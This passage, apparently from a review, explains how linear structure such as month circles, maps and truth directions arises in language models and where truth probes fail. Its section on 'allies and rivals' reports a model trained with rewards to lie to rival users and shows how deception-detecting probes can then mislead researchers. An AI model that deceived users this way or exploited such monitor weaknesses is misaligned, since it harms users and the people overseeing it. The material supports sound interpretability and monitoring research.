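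Places vary in two dimensions. For the 48 contiguous US states, Karkada and colleagues used a formula in which the matrix entry for two states depends only on the distance between them. The strongest patterns it predicts are waves that change slowly across the country, and the researchers found similar patterns in word embeddings and in Gemma. This helps explain a well-known 2024 result, in which Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark used linear probes to recover the latitude and longitude of places from a model's activations. Latitude rises steadily from south to north, and a weighted sum of waves can approximate a steady rise. A linear probe computes such a sum, so according to the theory it can recover latitude from enough slow waves, even if the model contains nothing like a column of coordinates.

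The approximation improves with more waves. Karkada and colleagues prove a limit on the squared error that shrinks roughly as r^(−1/D), where r is the number of components available to the probe and D is the number of dimensions of the subject (one for a timeline, two for a map). Halving the limit therefore takes about twice as many components for a timeline and four times as many for a map. They tested the timeline by fitting probes to the vectors for 60 of the years from 1900 to 2020 and predicting the dates of 60 others. As the number of components increased, the error on the fitted years fell as the theory predicts. With 60 components, however, a probe could fit its 60 years almost perfectly, and its error on the other years rose sharply.

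To test whether months form a circle only because people mention neighbouring months together, Karkada and colleagues set the entry for every pair of months in the Wikipedia matrix to 0, as if months occurred together exactly as often as chance would predict. They then computed 1,000-dimensional vectors for a vocabulary of 25,000 words. The months still formed a circle in the right order, and the products of their vectors even came close to the entries that had been replaced.

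The circle of months had come from the other words that appear near them. "December" appears near "ski" more often than "August" does, while "August" appears more often near "beach". Vectors with 1,000 dimensions can't reproduce every entry of such a large matrix, so the factorisation keeps the patterns that many words share, including season. Adding ten strongly seasonal words to a matrix that otherwise contained only the months was enough to restore the circle, but adding the number words from "one" to "seventeen" was not.

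Karkada and colleagues explain this with a latent variable, a quantity that affects the text without appearing in it as a word. Let t be the time of year that a passage concerns, and let t_i be the time at which word i is most common. The probability of the word is then

P(i | t) = P(i) [1 + g(t − t_i)]

where g is highest at zero and falls off on both sides. If words depend on each other only through the season, averaging over the year gives

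P(i, j) = P(i) P(j) [1 + K(t_i − t_j)]

where K is a function derived from g. How often two words occur together now depends only on the distance between their seasons, so the symmetry follows from the latent variable and doesn't have to be assumed. The relevant eigenvalues also grow with the number of seasonal words. When there are thousands of these, changing the 144 entries for pairs of months hardly affects the result.

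### How truth could become a direction

Unlike season, which can be a property of a single word, truth is a property of statements, so a truth direction must come from something the model computes as it processes a statement.

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, propose that this too involves a latent variable. They hypothesize that true statements tend to occur near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. For example, a claim that the Earth is flat is more likely after a claim that the moon landing was a hoax. If so, a model can predict text better by inferring whether the text so far is reliable.

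Their evidence from natural text is suggestive but indirect. Annotators had marked whether each event in 2,913 news articles was certain to have happened or certain not to have happened. About 2 per cent of events were marked as certain not to have happened, and two events from the same article both received that label about twice as often as chance would predict. But these labels record how the text presents an event. "The talks did not take place" counts as a negative case even if the sentence is true, so the figures may reflect clustering of denials rather than falsehoods.

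The main experiments use artificial data in which the hypothesis holds by design. Each example has four tokens:

x y x′ y′

In each example, the first and third items are subjects, such as "the capital of France" and "Churchill's nationality", and the second and fourth are attributes, such as "Paris" and "British". Each subject x has one correct attribute, g(x). With probability ρ, both attributes in an example are correct. Otherwise both are random. No word or style marks the false examples, so the model can identify them only by comparing an attribute with what it has learned about the subject.

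Suppose the model has memorised every correct attribute and must predict y′. If it ignores the first pair, it should always give the correct attribute a probability of about ρ. If it first works out whether the example is true, it can be certain in the true examples and spread its probability evenly in the false ones. With a large number of possible attributes, the average saving is

H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

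bits per prediction. This is a full bit when half the examples are true, but only 0.08 bits when 99 per cent are.

Ravfogel and colleagues examine how a model with a single layer obtains this saving. The layer averages contributions from the tokens read so far and adds the result to the current activation. In the trained model, a subject x contributes a prediction of its correct attribute and subtracts a marker for itself:

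−α₁ e(x) + β₁ u(g(x))

An attribute y contributes a marker for the subject it belongs to and subtracts the prediction of itself:

α₂ e(g⁻¹(y)) − β₂ u(y)

Here e(x) is the marker for x, u(y) is the prediction of y, and the four coefficients are positive. If all four are 1, the two contributions cancel completely for "France" and "Paris". For "France" and "Rome", nothing cancels and all four terms remain, so the activation is longer when the statement is false.

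The activations for true and false pairs can differ in length without being separable along any direction. For example, France–Paris and Italy–Rome are true pairs, while France–Rome and Italy–Paris are false. Before any further step, each activation is the sum of one part from the subject and one from the attribute, so the two true activations add up to the same vector as the two false ones. The true pairs therefore have the same total score as the false pairs along any direction, and no cut-off can have both true pairs above it and both false pairs below it.

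Layer normalisation, a standard step in transformers, solves this problem by rescaling every activation to the same length. In the toy model, each activation at the second token also contains a constant entry of 1 that marks its position. With the coefficients at 1, the activation has length √2 for a true statement and √3 for a false one. Dividing by the length turns the constant entry into 0.71 for true statements and 0.58 for false ones, so a cut-off between these numbers separates all true statements from all false ones. The rescaling also enlarges the model's prediction of the next attribute after a true statement, which makes the model more confident when confidence improves its predictions.

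When Ravfogel and colleagues trained all parts of a one-layer model on data that were 99 per cent true, it learned the correct attributes within the first 1,000 batches. A linear probe could separate true from false examples only after about 7,500 batches, and only when applied to activations taken after the normalisation step. The higher the share of true examples in the training data, the later this separation appeared. With no false examples, it never appeared in this model. Falsehoods in the training text may therefore help a model form a truth direction. Small transformers trained on English sentences about one relation at a time, such as where people work, also memorised first and separated true from false later. Ravfogel and colleagues left open whether a direction learned for one relation would work for another.

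They then tested models trained on ordinary text. In Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, the correct ending of a factual statement was about 4.5 times less probable after two false sentences than after true ones. A linear probe distinguished true from false statements with over 95 per cent accuracy in the middle and late layers. Adding a multiple of the difference of means to the activations at layer 11 tended to make the correct ending more probable, even after false sentences. These results fit the hypothesis, but a model that merely imitates the kind of text it is given would show the same sensitivity to false context.

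Pythia-6.9B's developers released copies of the model saved during training, so Ravfogel and colleagues could follow the order of events. The probe had to detect whether the preceding statements were true or false.

| Training step | Correct completions | AUROC of the probe | Extra uncertainty after false context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.47 | 0.01 |
| 3,000 | 24% | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 20,000 | 66% | 0.75 | 0.36 |
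| 143,000 | 88% | 0.83 | 0.52 |

Here the two phases overlap, perhaps because training keeps introducing new facts. More importantly, Ravfogel and colleagues found that the separation in Pythia builds up gradually across many layers, and they found no evidence that layer normalisation creates it. The toy model shows one way that prediction alone can produce a truth direction, but large models may form one differently.

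### Does the explanation debunk the geometry?

If word counts can produce all this, a sceptic may conclude that the geometry concerns only words. Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, take this view. They argue that models place Socrates, Plato and Athens close together because the names occur together in text, so the arrangement only looks like knowledge of the world. The reasoning can be set out as follows:

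1. The training text and the training method fully explain the geometry.
2. If we can fully explain the geometry without mentioning the world, it is no evidence about the world.
3. So the geometry is no evidence about the world.

The first premise is very plausible for a model trained only on text, even if nobody yet has the full explanation. The second premise is false. On a seismograph, the needle's movement fully explains the line on the paper, but the line is still evidence of an earthquake because the earthquake moved the needle. Facts about the world similarly affect what people write. If Oregon bordered Florida, people would write about the two states together much more often, and Oregon's vector would be somewhere else.

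The sceptic is right about one thing. The world affects the geometry of such a model only through the text, so

I(world; geometry) ≤ I(world; text)

where I is the information that one thing carries about another. However neat a circle or a plane may be, it can't contain more information about the world than the training text did. But this sets an upper limit on the information, and the limit may be high.

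Ackermann and Emanuilov also cite experiments in which an external checker prevented a model from giving any false answers. This suggests that the model makes mistakes without the checker, but it doesn't show that the model's states carry no information about the world.

The experiment with the months supports the reply to the sceptic. The circle survived after the months' connections to each other were removed, so it can't just reflect a habit of mentioning neighbouring months together. It also reflects the weather and what people do at different times of year. But the circle shows the seasons as the writers experience them. English Wikipedia links skiing with December, though August is a good month for skiing in Chile.

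Other parts of the geometry reflect text more than the world. Karkada and colleagues found that the curve of historical years has kinks at the two world wars because Wikipedia has so many articles about them. Gemma processes years digit by digit, so its activations for 1735, 1835 and 1935 are similar. Its strongest pattern for US states mostly picked out those with two-token names, such as New York and West Virginia, and the researchers left it out of their comparison. They could tell it was irrelevant because they already had a map of the states. For truth, the closest equivalent is a list of statements that people have already labelled.

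A more serious difficulty is that widely repeated errors shape text too. In the data of Ravfogel and colleagues, the "correct" attribute is the one that usually follows the subject. If we consistently replaced every correct attribute with a false one, the same mechanism would produce the same geometry. For about three decades before 1956, biology textbooks gave the number of human chromosomes as 48, when it is 46. A model trained on text from that period would probably have placed "Humans have 48 chromosomes" on the true side of the plane.

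If true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones, as hypothesised, then a model has a partial defence against common myths. It could in principle learn to group even a very common myth with other falsehoods if the myth mostly appears among them in unreliable texts. This wouldn't help with the chromosome error, which appeared in good textbooks, surrounded by true statements.

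The difference between Oregon and the chromosomes can be stated in terms of probability. How strongly the geometry supports a claim depends on the ratio

P(geometry | the claim is true) / P(geometry | the claim is false)

This ratio is very large for Oregon's position, because people would have written different things if the state were elsewhere. It is close to 1 for the chromosome count, because once the miscount was accepted, textbooks would have printed 48 whether or not it was right. So knowing that the geometry comes from text isn't enough to judge its value as evidence. We also need to know whether the people who wrote the text could have noticed if the claim were false.

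### When different models agree

If several models independently developed the same geometry, that might suggest the geometry reflects something real. To check whether they did, researchers need a way to compare models whose coordinates are unrelated. Training starts from random numbers, so even two runs of the same program can produce the same arrangement, rotated differently.

A common solution is to compare similarities within each model. For a set of inputs, one computes the similarity between every pair of activations in model A, which gives a table called a kernel:

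K_A(i, j) = a_i · a_j

Kernel alignment measures how well model A's table of similarities agrees with model B's. Representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience, often compares only the order of the similarities. Suppose model A's similarities are 0.9 for cat and kitten, 0.2 for kitten and truck, and 0.1 for cat and truck, while model B's are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The order is the same in both models, so the rank correlation is 1 even though the numbers differ. Procrustes alignment finds the rotation that brings one model's points as close as possible to the other's, then measures the remaining distance.

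In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that AI models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, an idea they called the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. They had found that larger and more capable models had more similar kernels, even when some processed text and others images. The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners who see only shadows on the wall of a cave. In the analogy, text and images are the shadows, and the models recover the objects that cast them.

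Their theoretical argument is closely related to the factorisation of co-occurrence matrices. As Ramidi and Scharp (2026) summarise it in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, the argument assumes that the world is a series of events and that each kind of data records every event without loss or ambiguity. Any two events then occur together as often in text as in images or sound, so all three kinds of data have the same co-occurrence matrix. Models that factorise this matrix must have the same geometry, apart from a rotation.

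Ramidi and Scharp accept that different models share a good deal of structure. They describe an experiment in which researchers matched an image model's categories to a language model's words without any paired examples. This classified 51 per cent of images correctly, compared with the 10 per cent expected from guessing. Some other similarities they survey are much weaker, such as a correlation of about 0.09 between a language model and recordings of brain activity.

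Ramidi and Scharp object to what Huh and colleagues infer from this. Models could share a structure that is inaccurate, or one that is accurate but doesn't describe reality at its most fundamental level. For example, the word for "dragon" is close to the words for "serpent" and "monster" in both English and Portuguese, and pictures of dragons resemble pictures of serpents. Real dragons can't explain this agreement, because none exist. Ramidi and Scharp also reject the assumption that every text or image records an event, since much writing does not.

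Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, object that kernel alignment does not address the disjunction problem. Two models could each have a direction that tracks what people commonly assert, and the two directions could match perfectly even though neither represents truth.

The measurements are also in question. According to Landau and Keren, Gröger and colleagues showed in 2026 that larger models offer more opportunities for accidental similarity, which can raise their alignment scores. Once they corrected for this, many of the original effects disappeared, though some more modest, local alignment remained.

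*What Arranges Features in Activation Space?* describes experiments in which transformers and three older kinds of network learned to predict the same artificial sequences. All four developed the geometry expected from the mathematics of each sequence. This is good evidence that the geometry doesn't depend much on the design of the network. It also means that models trained on the same data can be expected to develop similar geometry whether or not the data are accurate.

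Agreement between models is better evidence of accuracy when the models tend to make different mistakes. Suppose two models each correctly classify 80 per cent of statements as true or false. If their errors are independent, they are both right 64 per cent of the time and both wrong 4 per cent of the time, so when they agree they are right in 64 of 68 cases, or 94 per cent. If both have learned the same errors from the same text, they always agree but are right only 80 per cent of the time.

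Most large language models learn from overlapping collections of web pages and books, so the second case is probably closer to reality for truth directions. Agreement between a text model and an image model can be better evidence on some subjects. Photographs would show horses with four legs even if every book said they had five. But photographs don't show how long goldfish remember things or how many chromosomes people have. People also choose what to photograph. Ramidi and Scharp raise the possibility that shared structure reflects human brains and conditions on Earth.

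A useful check would be to compare models on claims that common sources get wrong but experiments have since settled. If two models agree as strongly on these claims as on others, and give the same wrong answers, their agreement elsewhere should add little to our confidence in either.

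## Why labelled examples cannot settle what a direction measures

A researcher fits a truth probe to statements labelled true or false. If some other property agrees with truth on every one of those statements, labelling them by that property would give the same labels, so no method of fitting a probe to them can reveal which property the probe measures. This is the identification problem, and adding more statements doesn't solve it if the two properties agree on those as well.

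### Green and grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the problem its best-known form. Suppose someone has examined 1,000 emeralds and all of them are green. It seems reasonable to conclude that all emeralds are green. In his *new riddle of induction*, Goodman defines a rival predicate, "grue". An object is grue if it is green and someone has observed it before now, or if it is blue and nobody has observed it before now. All 1,000 emeralds are grue as well as green. By the same reasoning, all emeralds are grue, so the next one dug up should be blue.

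Whether a word's definition mentions a time depends on which words we start with. We start with "green" and "blue", so our definition of "grue" mentions a time, which makes the word look rigged. People who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen", which applies to blue things observed before now and green things not yet observed, would have to define "green" as "grue if observed before now, and bleen otherwise".

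The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014) explains that the puzzle shows learning from experience requires distinguishing projectible predicates, which we may extend to new cases, from the rest. Goodman proposed that "green" is better entrenched than "grue", meaning that people have used it in many more past predictions. *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory* (Cambridge University Press, online 2022) argues that this doesn't solve the problem. Probes face the form of the problem described in the encyclopedia entry *Goodman, Nelson Henry*, in which a method that is free to extend any regularity in its data is also free to extend the grue-like ones.

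### A small numerical case

Suppose each activation vector in a toy model has two entries. The first is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. The second is 3 for a statement that people often assert and −3 for one they rarely assert. A researcher fits a probe only to statements about Paris, where all the true statements are often asserted and all the false ones are rarely asserted.

| Statement | Used for fitting | Activation | Score along (1, 0) | Score along (0, 1) | Score along (1, 3) |
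|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true, often asserted) | yes | (1, 3) | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| Paris is in Peru (false, rarely asserted) | yes | (−1, −3) | −1 | −3 | −10 |
| Goldfish can remember things for months (true, rarely asserted) | no | (1, −3) | 1 | −3 | −8 |
| Goldfish have a memory of three seconds (false, often asserted) | no | (−1, 3) | −1 | 3 | 8 |

All three directions rank the Paris statements perfectly. The difference of means is (2, 6), which ranks statements in the same order as (1, 3). Logistic regression with the usual penalty on large weights finds the same direction. On the goldfish statements, the resulting probe has an AUROC of 0 because the entry for assertion outweighs the entry for truth.

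Now suppose the sizes were reversed, with 3 and −3 for truth and 1 and −1 for assertion. The same procedure would give the direction (3, 1), which ranks the goldfish statements correctly. If the researcher rescaled both entries to the same spread before fitting, as is common, the direction would be (1, 1) and the goldfish statements would tie. The AUROC can therefore be 0, 0.5 or 1 for the same statements and labels, depending on how strongly the model encodes each property and how the researcher prepares the activations.

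### Allies and rivals

Researchers have proposed truth probes for detecting deception. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows that an ambiguity in the labels can make such a probe score below chance on a model that has learned to deceive. We therefore can't conclude from that score alone that the model has hidden the truth or stopped representing it.

The experiment is a game in which each trial's prompt states a secret bit, for example that an access flag is set to 1. A user who claims to be an ally or a rival asks for the value. The model should tell an ally the truth and give a rival the opposite value. It answers with one of two letters, whose meanings are given in the prompt. The letters and their meanings change from trial to trial so that a probe can't succeed by associating a fixed letter with a value. Jayabahu records four labels for each trial. The table shows a pair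 of trials that differ only in whether the user is an ally or a rival, with L standing for 0 and K for 1.

| Label | What it records | Ally | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | the secret bit | 1 | 1 |
| Prescribed answer | the bit that the model should report | 1 | 0 |
| Letter | whether the correct letter for that report comes first (0) or second (1) in the alphabet | 0 (K) | 1 (L) |
| Actual answer | the bit that the model does report | depends on the model | depends on the model |

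The prescribed answer resembles "grue" because it equals the truth on ally trials and the opposite of the truth on rival trials. We could just as well start from the prescribed answer and define truth as that answer on ally trials and its opposite on rival trials, in the same way that "green" can be defined from "grue".

On ally trials the two labels are identical, so fitting a probe to truth and fitting one to the prescribed answer are the same calculation and give the same scores. AUROC compares pairs of trials, one whose bit is 1 and one whose bit is 0. On rival trials the prescribed answer is 0 whenever the bit is 1, so using it as the label reverses which trial in each pair ought to score higher. Every pair that counted as right now counts as wrong, and ties count as half in both cases. Therefore

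AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1 − AUROC for truth.

Jayabahu confirmed the equation in 751 combinations of experimental set-up and layer, but the equation follows from the labels alone, so this only checks that the code works.

The main result comes from Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, which Jayabahu trained to play the game with rewards. The model gained 1 point for telling an ally the truth and 1.5 for lying to a rival, and it lost 1 point for lying to an ally and 2 for telling a rival the truth. After training, it gave a false answer on every rival trial in the evaluation and a true answer on at least 99.8 per cent of ally trials. Jayabahu then fitted a logistic regression probe to the last layer's activations at the end of the prompt, just before the model's answer. Fitted to ally trials only, the probe had an average AUROC for truth of 0.006 on rival trials across three training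 runs, which is 0.994 for the prescribed answer. Fitted to ally and rival trials together, it had an AUROC for truth of 1.000 in all three runs. Truth was therefore still decodable from the same activations, although it had seemed to be gone when the probe was fitted to ally trials only.

Layer depth also mattered. In earlier layers of Gemma, a probe fitted to ally trials alone followed the truth on rival trials. It began to fail at around layer 24 of 42, and its score was close to 0 at the end. So the same labels produced a direction that followed the truth in earlier layers and the prescribed answer in later ones. Jayabahu notes a similar result from Mallen and colleagues in 2024, who fitted probes where a model answered truthfully and then applied them where it didn't. Probes in the middle layers usually followed the truth, while those in later layers sometimes followed the output.

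Two other models trained on the game, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, learned to give every rival the same value regardless of the bit. Probes fitted to their ally trials still tracked the truth on rival trials, with AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969. When Jayabahu trained the same Llama model with different settings, it learned to deceive rivals reliably, and the AUROC was 0.056, a result also consistent with the labels.

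Even the inverted probe in Gemma has more than one interpretation, because its score may follow either the answer the task requires or the answer the model is about to output. The two can be told apart only on trials where the model makes a mistake, and Gemma made none on the rival trials.

The evidence that these activations still carry information about truth has two important limits. Fitting to both kinds of trial used about 700 examples instead of 350, including rival trials labelled with the correct bit. Jayabahu didn't run a comparison with equal amounts of data, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from separating the labels. People also can't use this remedy until they have labelled examples of a model's deception.

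The other limit is that the prompt states the bit, so the direction may simply read a copy that the model has carried forward. Jayabahu therefore tried a version in which the model has to work the bit out. The prompt might say that queue P holds 74 items and queue Q holds 21, and that the bit is 1 if P holds fewer than Q. Some prompts use "more" instead of "fewer", so neither the rule nor the position of the larger number gives the answer alone. In Gemma, with instructions to deceive rivals but no special training, a probe fitted to both kinds of trial was at chance through layer 16 and later reached 1.000, whereas a stated bit was decodable by layer 4. The delay suggests that the probe was reading something the model had computed, but no model in this version deceived rivals reliably. Three attempts at training with rewards failed to produce a model that was truthful to allies and deceptive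 to rivals about an inferred bit.

### Refitted and frozen probes

When researchers compare a model under different prompts, they can fit a new probe for each prompt or use a frozen probe, which keeps one direction fixed. If a refitted probe gives a different result, the difference may come from the activations or from the direction.

Jayabahu compared the two approaches in Llama-3.1-8B, using 15 versions of the instruction to deceive rivals and a simpler game without the letter code. Jayabahu trained all the probes on ally trials only, fitting the frozen probe under a reference instruction and then applying it to the other 14. On rival trials, the refitted probes had AUROCs for truth between 0.080 and 1.000, while the frozen probe stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. Taken alone, the refitted probes' low scores could suggest that some wordings reverse the model's representation of truth.

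The largest gap occurred with an instruction that demanded a lie on every rival request. For that instruction, the refitted and frozen probes both classified all the held-out ally trials correctly. On the same rival trials, the refitted probe had an AUROC of 0.080 and the frozen probe 0.986. A researcher with only ally trials would have had no reason to prefer either probe.

This is possible partly because the model has 4,096 dimensions and each probe learned from only about 350 ally trials. Adding a vector at right angles to all 350 activations to the probe's direction changes none of their scores, and such vectors span at least 3,746 dimensions. The penalty on large weights selects one direction by favouring the smallest that fits well, but it uses no information about rival trials.

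Freezing a probe doesn't guarantee a better measurement. Jayabahu also froze directions fitted to both kinds of trial in the game with a stated bit and applied them to the game with an inferred bit. In the version of Gemma trained with rewards, their AUROC fell as low as 0.282, while refitted probes reached 1.000 by layer 24. A frozen probe shows whether the same direction still works under new conditions and a refitted one shows whether any direction does, but neither result identifies the property that the direction represents.

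### Searching without labels

If labels can't distinguish truth from the features that accompany it, one alternative is to search for truth without labels. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed searching for truth by its logical structure, partly because human labels contain human errors. "Yes" and "no" can't both be correct answers to a clear yes-or-no question, and they argued that few other features in a language model would satisfy constraints of this kind.

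Their method, contrast-consistent search, starts by turning each question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It subtracts the average activation of the "yes" texts from each "yes" activation and does the same for the "no" texts, so that the probe can't simply detect which word comes last. The probe then assigns each text a probability of being true, p⁺ for the "yes" version and p⁻ for the "no" version. Training adjusts the direction and offset to minimise the average over all questions of

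[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min{p⁺, p⁻}²

The left-hand term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that always answered 0.5 would make it zero, so the right-hand term is small only when one of the probabilities is close to 0. The pair (0.9, 0.1) has a loss of 0.01, while (0.5, 0.5) has a loss of 0.25. The method then averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ and predicts "yes" if the result is above 0.5. The loss doesn't determine which of the two groups of answers is the true one, so for their evaluation, Burns and colleagues chose the assignment with the higher accuracy.

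Across ten datasets, the method answered 71.2 per cent of questions correctly on average, compared with 67.2 per cent for the models' own answers after a correction for bias towards one answer. Logistic regression trained with labels reached 83.7 per cent. When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, the accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, but the method's accuracy rose slightly, from 82.1 to 83.8 per cent. These results suggest that the method was finding something different from the model's output, but they don't show that the logical constraints had identified truth.

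Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the constraints don't do so. Take any property h that divides the questions into two groups, such as whether a question has an even number of letters, with h = 1 for one group and h = 0 for the other. Let the probe give p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. Then the loss for every question is

[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² + min{h, 1 − h}² = 0 + 0 = 0

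because one of h and 1 − h is always 0. No probe can have a lower loss, and this one classifies questions by the number of letters.

Real probes give probabilities between 0 and 1, so Farquhar and colleagues proved a second theorem. Whatever probe one starts with, one can make it follow an arbitrary property without changing its loss, by replacing both p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ on each question where its verdict disagrees with that property. The proof requires a small correction to the loss, since the original rewards probabilities near 0 but not those near 1. The corrected right-hand term is

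min{p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺, 1 − p⁻}²

With this term, the pairs (0.9, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.8) both have a loss of 0.02, even though they give opposite answers.

These theorems show only that a function with the right values exists, not that a linear probe can compute it from a model's activations or that training would find it. For example, a model may well have no direction for the number of letters in a question. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested whether real probes find properties other than truth.

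One test used probes to classify film reviews as positive or negative in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model from DeepMind. The probes did this well with ordinary prompts, but their accuracy fell to 50 per cent when each text ended with "Banana" or "Shed" at random. Many of the probes from contrast-consistent search instead distinguished the two words perfectly. Not all of the 50 probes did so, although they differed only in their random starting values.

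Another prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, which was also random. The probes mostly predicted her opinion and not the sentiment of the review. But Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may have detected only whether the word in Alice's opinion matched the answer at the end of the text. These data don't show whether the probes detected this simpler property or what Alice thinks.

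Alice's opinion was less explicit in a third test, which asked for the topic of a text. The examples in the prompt described Alice as disliking capitalism and giving the wrong answer whenever the topic is a company. For new texts about companies, almost half of the probes from contrast-consistent search gave the answer Alice would give. These probes did well on other topics, so they hadn't simply failed to learn the task.

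Farquhar and colleagues also compared the method with principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most and does not use logic. When they applied it to the differences between the two activations for each question, it gave answers similar to those from contrast-consistent search. This suggests that the probes succeeded mainly because the texts were paired and the right property was prominent in the activations. Alice's opinion had less effect on the probes for T5-FLAN-XXL, a model further trained to follow instructions. Those probes tracked her opinion only after she had repeated it several times.

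*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tries to repair the method by using clusters to remove distracting features before the search. Its premise is that eliminating the difference between "yes" and "no" texts removes only the most prominent feature, and the next most prominent may not be knowledge. A search without labels therefore has the same problem as the toy probe for Paris and goldfish, where the result depended on the relative size of the entries.

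### Conflicting cases and simpler explanations

The most direct way to narrow down what a direction measures is to collect cases where the candidate properties would give different labels. Rival trials separate truth from the prescribed answer, and a bit that the model must infer separates a computed answer from one copied from the prompt. The goldfish statements could test whether a probe measures how often people assert a claim. Each set of cases can rule out a property only if a researcher knows the correct labels where that property differs from truth.

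Labelled examples can't rule out every alternative account of what a direction measures. Suppose a researcher has 700 labelled statements and wants to apply a probe to 1,000 new ones, using activations with 4,096 entries. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to divide the new statements into true and false, and only one is correct. With only 1,700 points in 4,096 dimensions, a hyperplane can normally produce any of these divisions while also classifying all 700 labelled statements correctly, so requiring the probe to be linear doesn't exclude any of them.

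Researchers exclude nearly all of these hyperplanes by assuming that the right one is simple or that truth is prominent in the activations. Both are reasonable working hypotheses, because most of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ divisions are as arbitrary as "grue" and nothing in a model's training would have led it to encode them. But simplicity depends on the description, and "grue" is simple to people who grew up with the word. For a linear probe, simplicity also depends on the scale of the activations. Burns and colleagues found that truth was often prominent, but Farquhar and colleagues showed that a few words in the prompt could make something else more prominent.

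They also doubt that only a handful of other features could be mistaken for truth. A model that predicts text from the internet would benefit from features that represent what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe. A consistent set of beliefs obeys the same logical constraints as truth, so adding more logical constraints wouldn't necessarily exclude these features.

The most troublesome rivals to truth, as accounts of what a direction measures, are simple and familiar properties. For example, "what well-informed people assert" is about as simple as truth and agrees with it on almost every statement that a careful researcher would label. Separating the two requires claims that well-informed people got wrong, such as the old claim that humans have 48 chromosomes, and a researcher can label those correctly only after somebody has discovered the mistake.

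## Whether one direction separates true from false across kinds of statement

Adding the word "not" to a statement is the easiest way to separate truth from the properties that accompany it. "The city of Paris is in Peru" is false and "The city of Paris is not in Peru" is true, although both mention the same two places. An early truth classifier failed this test, and researchers have since disagreed about whether models have one truth direction for all statements or a different one for each kind.

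### Adding "not"

In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a small neural network, rather than a linear probe, to classify statements as true or false from a model's activations. The statements covered cities, animals, scientific facts and other topics, and the classifier did well even on a topic it hadn't seen. But all its training statements were affirmative. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) reports that accuracy fell by roughly 20 per cent when Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann added "not" to such statements. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the classifier had learned a property that correlates with truth only in statements like its training statements.

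Marks and Tegmark suggested that one such property could be how closely the terms in a statement are associated. Paris and France are closely associated, so a score for association would be high for both the true statement that Paris is in France and the false statement that it is not. In LLaMA-2-70B, an open model from Meta, the truth of statements about cities had a correlation of 0.85 with the log probability that the model gave them. For the negated versions the correlation was −0.63, because the model gives France the highest probability of any country after "The city of Paris is not in".

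Marks and Tegmark also plotted the directions along which true and false statements separated in different datasets. These directions often lined up, but not always. In LLaMA-2-13B, statements of the form "x is larger than y" separated in the opposite direction to statements of the form "x is smaller than y", but in the 70-billion-parameter model both kinds separated along the same direction. The directions also changed across the layers of the 13-billion-parameter model. Affirmative and negated statements about cities separated in opposite directions in the early layers, then in perpendicular directions, and finally in the same direction in later layers.

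Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the failure on negation with two directions instead of one. They approximate the activation of statement j on topic i as

a_ij ≈ μ_i + τ_ij t_G + τ_ij p_i t_P

Here μ_i is the average activation for the topic, τ_ij is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p_i is 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The vector t_G is a general truth direction, which points from false to true for both affirmative and negated statements. The vector t_P points from false to true for affirmative statements but from true to false for negated ones.

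Suppose a researcher fits a difference-of-means probe to affirmative statements only. The true and false means differ by 2(t_G + t_P), so this is the probe's direction. For negated statements, the means differ by 2(t_G − t_P). The gap between the average scores of true and false negated statements is therefore

4(t_G + t_P)ᵀ(t_G − t_P) = 4(|t_G|² − |t_P|²)

If t_P is longer than t_G, the probe tends to score false negated statements above true ones. If the two are equally long, true and false negated statements get the same average score, and the probe does no better than chance on them. Fitting the probe to equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements cancels t_P and leaves t_G.

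Bürger and colleagues estimated both vectors, t_G and t_P, from layer 12 of Llama-3-8B. t_G separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98 when affirmative and negated statements were pooled. On topics excluded from the fitting, t_P had an AUROC near 1 for affirmative statements and near 0 for negated ones, which means it ranked false negated statements above true ones. Adding statements with "and" or "or", or statements in German, did not reveal another important direction. The plane containing t_G and t_P accounted for only about 10 per cent of the variation in the raw activations, and they claim only that the model represents truth in at least two dimensions.

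Their choice of layer mattered. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, repeated the analysis at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B, a later version of the same model. At layer 7, t_P explained about 38 per cent of the variation related to truth and t_G about 10 per cent. At layer 12 each explained about a third, and in the middle layers t_G explained more than t_P. A probe fitted to affirmative statements about cities behaved roughly as the formula implies. Its AUROC on negated statements was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10 and recovered in the middle layers. Yet from layer 4 onwards it was almost perfect on held-out affirmative statements, so a researcher who chose an early layer and tested only on those statements would not have noticed the problem.

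### Rewording and invented names

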